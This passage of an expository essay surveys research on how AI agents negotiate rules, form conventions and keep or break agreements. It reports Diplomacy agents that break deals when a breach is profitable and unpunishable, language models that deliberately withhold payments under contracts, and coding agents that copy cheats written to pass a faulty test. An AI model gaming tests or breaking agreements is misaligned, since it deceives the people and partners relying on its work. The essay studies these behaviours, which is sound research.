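| Rota | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Coin toss between the two (average) | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 18 |

A utilitarian standard maximises the total and favours priority for large jobs. An egalitarian standard maximises the smaller share and favours the rota. The Nash standard maximises the product of the two gains and favours the coin toss. All three are impartial because swapping the names of A and B would not change how they rank outcomes. If A's designer chose the utilitarian standard and B's designer chose the egalitarian one, each agent could reject the other's proposal in good faith.

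Impartial standards do exclude some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), where the second player prefers the second outcome but no impartial standard would select it. In a symmetric game, where the players could swap positions without changing anything, every impartial standard selects a fair coin toss. The difficulty arises in asymmetric games with more than one defensible outcome.

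Payments could sometimes remove it. If A and B gave large jobs priority and A paid B the equivalent of 3 hours, each would gain 5. No other division would do better by any of the three standards. But the agents could not agree to this under a protocol that let them propose rules but not payments.

Stastny and colleagues tested their argument on learning agents, using two algorithms. With the first, LOLA, each agent takes into account how its behaviour will change what the other learns. With the second, a form of tit-for-tat, an agent learns to cooperate according to a chosen standard and punishes a partner that departs from it. The researchers trained the agents in pairs, then made agents from different pairs play each other, as might happen if two companies trained their systems separately.

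Agents that had not trained together typically cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a similar game about collecting coins. In two asymmetric games where more than one outcome could be considered fair, they did slightly worse than partners that had trained together if they shared a standard of fairness, and much worse if their standards differed.

In one of the asymmetric games, a disagreement about fairness can also look like a breach. Two agents can collect a shared coin by stepping on it together, but one gains more from it than the other. An egalitarian would sometimes let the agent that gains less take a coin for itself. The tit-for-tat agents treated some well-meant moves as defection and punished them. In a similar setting, Stastny and colleagues prove that two agents can end up punishing each other permanently, with each earning no more than it could secure against an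 opponent trying only to harm it.

Their remedy is to give an agent a set of standards instead of one. When its partner behaves unexpectedly, the agent first checks whether the partner is following a different standard. If so, the agent picks again at random from its own set. It punishes only behaviour that no standard explains. In the simpler of the asymmetric games, agents then failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common.

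However, a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If A accepts either priority or the rota and B accepts only the rota, they always end up with the rota. A still gains 4 hours, but B's designer is rewarded for building a stubborn agent. If both designers build stubborn agents that insist on different rules, the agents save nothing. Stastny and colleagues regard this tradeoff between flexibility and exploitability as fundamental, and their argument applies even if agents can exchange messages.

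The agents in these experiments made no proposals. With a bargaining language they would discover their disagreement sooner, because a counterproposal reveals what the other side wants, but they would still have to settle it. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate about the principles themselves, though agents could disagree about those for the same reasons. The designers could also agree on a standard before deploying their agents.

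### From neighbours to a whole society

The agents that negotiate a rule are often only a small part of the group that needs it. *The Emergence of Norms via Contextual Agreements in Open Societies* (Vouros, 2015) studies how agreements between neighbours might lead to a convention for everyone.

In Vouros's model, agents have to schedule joint tasks, and each agent can have more than one role. A worker may also be a family member, for example, and cannot meet its boss and its family in the same period. Each role has its own preferences and names for the periods. If a worker calls the morning "period 1" and its boss uses that name for the afternoon, they could agree on period 1 and then miss each other. A society has a convention only when every worker and every boss have settled on the same period for their meetings.

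The agents have no formal moves for accepting or rejecting. Each one sends its neighbours its chosen period and what it takes their names for the periods to mean, and then compares its choice with the ones that come back. It learns from a reward of the form

reward = a × (own preferences and constraints) + b × (feedback from neighbours) + (payoff from the task).

A match with a neighbour scores 3 and a mismatch scores −5. Vouros set b at ten times a, which gave the agents a strong built-in motive to conform. Agents whose owners cared more about their own schedules might converge more slowly or not at all, although Vouros reports that the method also works with other values.

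The table gives the average number of rounds until the agents agreed, in networks where each had about four neighbours and neighbours learned from shared rewards:

| Agents | 90% agree | All agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 230 | 278 |
| 50 | 467 | 680 |
| 100 | 534 | 901 |
| 200 | 769 | not within 1,000 |

In a large society, the last tenth of the agents can take almost as long to adopt a rule as all the others. Treating a rule as a norm once 90% of agents follow it therefore leaves out much of the difficulty. It also matters who the remaining agents are. If they are scattered, they may cause only occasional clashes, but if they all use the same machine, the rule has failed on that machine.

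Some societies may never agree fully. Suppose one worker deals only with boss I and another deals only with boss J. Each pair can settle on a period that works, but the two periods may differ. Vouros points out that such isolated agents can prevent a society-wide norm, but the experiments left them out. The disagreement does little harm until one of the workers moves to the other boss. But if the rule were about a shared machine, the isolated agents would at least need to receive the proposal, even if they had no vote.

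### Conventions that nobody proposed

Language models can reach a convention without bargaining. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 copies of a model at random. Each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they did not. The agents remembered only their last five interactions and did not know they belonged to a larger group.

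With three of the four models tested, the whole population settled on one letter by the fifteenth round. The fourth, the older Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents converged at a similar speed. Convergence was faster than in Vouros's societies, though the rounds are not directly comparable. The task was also much easier, because no agent had a stake in which letter won and random pairing left no agent isolated.

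The agents in SCARCE could propose a tie-break and later cite it as established, but these agents had only their memories of success and failure. In one test with two letters, an agent that matched its partner in its first interaction repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that failed to match switched 97.3% of the time.

However, the population favoured some letters over equivalent ones. In tests with the letters M and Q, agents showed no significant preference at first, but one appeared by their third interaction. After one history of two failed attempts, agents chose M 85% of the time, but when the letters in that history were swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. A small asymmetry in how the model responds to its memory can determine what a whole population does, and testing a single agent without a memory would not reveal it.

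Explicit bargaining may be worth using when the options differ in quality, because a proposal gives agents at least one alternative to consider, while agents that drift into a convention may never compare the options. Drift seems good enough when any shared choice will do.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds to the criticism that such results are indistinguishable from data leakage, in which a model reproduces something from its training data. If the models did recognise the game, they might do worse at forming conventions in unfamiliar situations. But the populations would still have settled on a shared letter, which is enough for someone who only needs the agents to coordinate.

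### Broken deals in Diplomacy

An agent that matches its partner's letter has no reason to switch, so these conventions do not test compliance when breaking a rule pays. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, tested it in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. All the players move at the same time, after a phase of negotiation in which they can promise anything. Kramár and colleagues gave existing game-playing agents two protocols:

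- In the Mutual Proposal protocol, two players can agree only on peace for the coming turn, meaning that neither attacks the other or helps a third player to do so. The agreement holds if both propose it.
- In the Propose-Choose protocol, each player can offer every other player a deal that specifies all the moves of both for the coming turn. It then chooses one of the deals that it has made or received, and a deal holds if both parties choose it.

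The agents simulated how the game might continue under possible deals and looked for those that scored well by the Nash standard. Because they all used the same standard, they could not disagree about what was fair. When the program enforced deals, negotiating agents won up to 2.5 times as often as non-negotiating agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 56% more often under Mutual Proposal.

Kramár and colleagues then let agents break their deals. A Simple Deviator accepts deals and ignores them. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the deal and looks for the move that best exploits this. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their deals.

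Two kinds of agent responded to a breach. A Binary Negotiator refuses to deal with the offender for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent goes further and chooses the move that maximises

(its own chance of winning) − (the offender's chance of winning).

Suppose one move gives the Sanctioning Agent a 20% chance of winning and the offender 15%, and another gives them 18% and 8%. The Sanctioning Agent picks the second because the gap between their chances is 10 points rather than 5. Punishing the offender lowers its own chance of winning by two points.

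Refusing to deal with offenders greatly reduced their advantage, and actively punishing them worked better. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the agents that punished them.

A more sophisticated offender, the Learned Deviator, adapted by keeping its deals until the immediate gain from a breach was large and the other players were too weak to retaliate. Against six Sanctioning Agents, it honoured at least 99.7% of its deals under both protocols and won only 1% to 2% more often than they did. In the few games where it broke a deal, it did so late, on average at turn 82 of 101 under Mutual Proposal. It won about 53% of those games, compared with at most 14% for an average player among seven, partly because it waited until it was already strong.

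An agent can therefore comply at a high rate and still break the rule when it matters most. Judged by its number of breaches, the Learned Deviator would seem almost perfectly honest. For rules about a shared machine, it would help to check compliance separately in situations where a breach is profitable and hard to punish. The Diplomacy deals also lasted only one turn, so they do not show how long agents would keep a standing rule.

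The problem of broken agreements disappears if the software makes every agent keep its promises. *Agent Madoff* (Tan, 2019) describes a negotiator for a 2017 Diplomacy competition that had this restriction. The agent still scores each opponent's friendliness, adding 5 points when the opponent supports it and subtracting 10 when the opponent attacks, because opponents can harm it in ways that no deal forbids.

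### Breaches by language models

Sajja and Zimmermann measured how often language models break agreements that nobody enforces. They gave the models 180 ready-made supply contracts and partners that cooperated for as long as the models did. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment once all the goods had arrived. Like the Learned Deviator, it waited until its partner had little left to withhold.

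The models broke contracts about as often when the chance of being able to fulfil them was 95% as when it was 55%, so difficult terms do not explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning classified 94% of customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56% of suppliers'.

However, how often the models breached first depended heavily on their instructions. Sajja and Zimmermann had at first told the models only to maximise their own gain. When the researchers told them not to breach first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, first breaches fell to between 3% and 13% of games, and profits generally fell too. An owner who wants an agent to keep its agreements should therefore tell it to, but a competitor may prefer the extra profit. The models had not negotiated these contracts, so it remains unclear whether doing so would have made them more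 likely to keep to the terms.

The measured rate of breaches also depends on what counts as a promise. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) defines "agreement abandonment" to include even cases where an agent says something like "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" and then does something else without warning its partner. Under the four-move protocol, only an accepted deal would bind the agent. The wider definition catches more behaviour that misleads a partner, but it could discourage agents from thinking aloud about possible rules.

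Some agents promise things that they cannot do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) separates these cases from broken promises, because the failure is already certain when the agent makes the promise. For example, an agent might accept a duty to warn others when memory runs low at night, although its owner shuts it down every evening. Sanctions cannot make such an agent comply. The group would have to check what the agent can do before the agent accepts the duty, much as Boella and colleagues require every deal to be within the agents' powers.

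### What a rejection leaves behind

Agents also learn from one another whether a rule matters. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code written only to pass a test. An honest agent could either report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test.

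When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

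Rejecting a cheat evidently helps, but Vaid concludes that it gives little protection. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the record still cheated. That was roughly a third of the rate after an accepted cheat and almost five times the rate for agents working alone.

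The label may be part of the problem. When an automatic check assigned it, "rejected" meant only that the code had failed, and honest code that failed received the same label. Agents therefore had little reason to read it as disapproval. They could also still see a method that worked in the record, regardless of the label.

Something similar could happen when agents bargain over rules. Suppose an agent proposes that a large job should not count as large if its owner splits it in half, and the others reject this. Every agent now knows how to get around the limit, but none has agreed to forbid splitting jobs, because the rejection only leaves the old rule in place. In the four-move protocol, "reject" does not distinguish between "we do not want this rule" and "nobody should do this".

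A group that wants to forbid the behaviour should follow the rejection with a proposal for an explicit ban. Giving reasons would also help. In Vaid's experiments, a chat message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule against cheating reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Timing also mattered. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat. An objector should therefore speak before the vote on a harmful rule, because a later warning may achieve little.

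Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. Removing rejected rules would conflict with the need to know what the group has already considered, but a program could hide those proposals and still block repeats.

These inferences extend findings about code to rules. Vaid's agents judged one another's work, not proposals, and the experimenter set the rule against cheating. Agents might be less likely to copy breaches of a rule they had helped to make, but the experiments did not test this.

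### When members change

In the experiments of Ashery and colleagues, a population that had settled on a letter kept it indefinitely, but no members left. A single newcomer would probably adapt quickly, since an agent that failed in its first interaction nearly always switched. A large group of newcomers could behave differently, especially if they arrived with a habit of their own.

Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a different letter from the one the group had settled on. When the number of these agents passed a critical level, the whole population switched to their letter. That level depended on the convention, and a letter that the model was biased towards was harder to displace. Earlier theoretical models had put the critical share at 10% to 40%, and an experiment with people had put it at about 25%. A formal vote would not protect a group against such a takeover unless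 the group also enforced its rules.

Vaid came closer to replacing members. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and then continued to a new problem cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the difference disappeared. This is reassuring about bad habits, but good habits might be lost just as easily. A group that wants newcomers to follow a rule should give them the rule itself rather than rely on notes written for another purpose.

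Enforcement can also weaken while the members stay the same. Punishing an offender lowers a Sanctioning Agent's own chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues found that a learning agent may therefore be tempted to leave the punishing to others, or to start breaking deals itself. As remedies, they suggest repeated games against the same opponents, reputations that carry over between games, or something like a court. Each would need a record that outlasts the agents that witnessed a breach.

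If the rule is explicit, the group can at least require newcomers to accept it before they use the machine. This keeps the number of adoptions high, but newcomers accept a rule they had no part in choosing, and they may bring a different standard of fairness. If a tenth of the agents are replaced every month, fewer than half of those that originally accepted the rule will remain after seven months. A vote to renew the rule around then would show whether the current members still support it.
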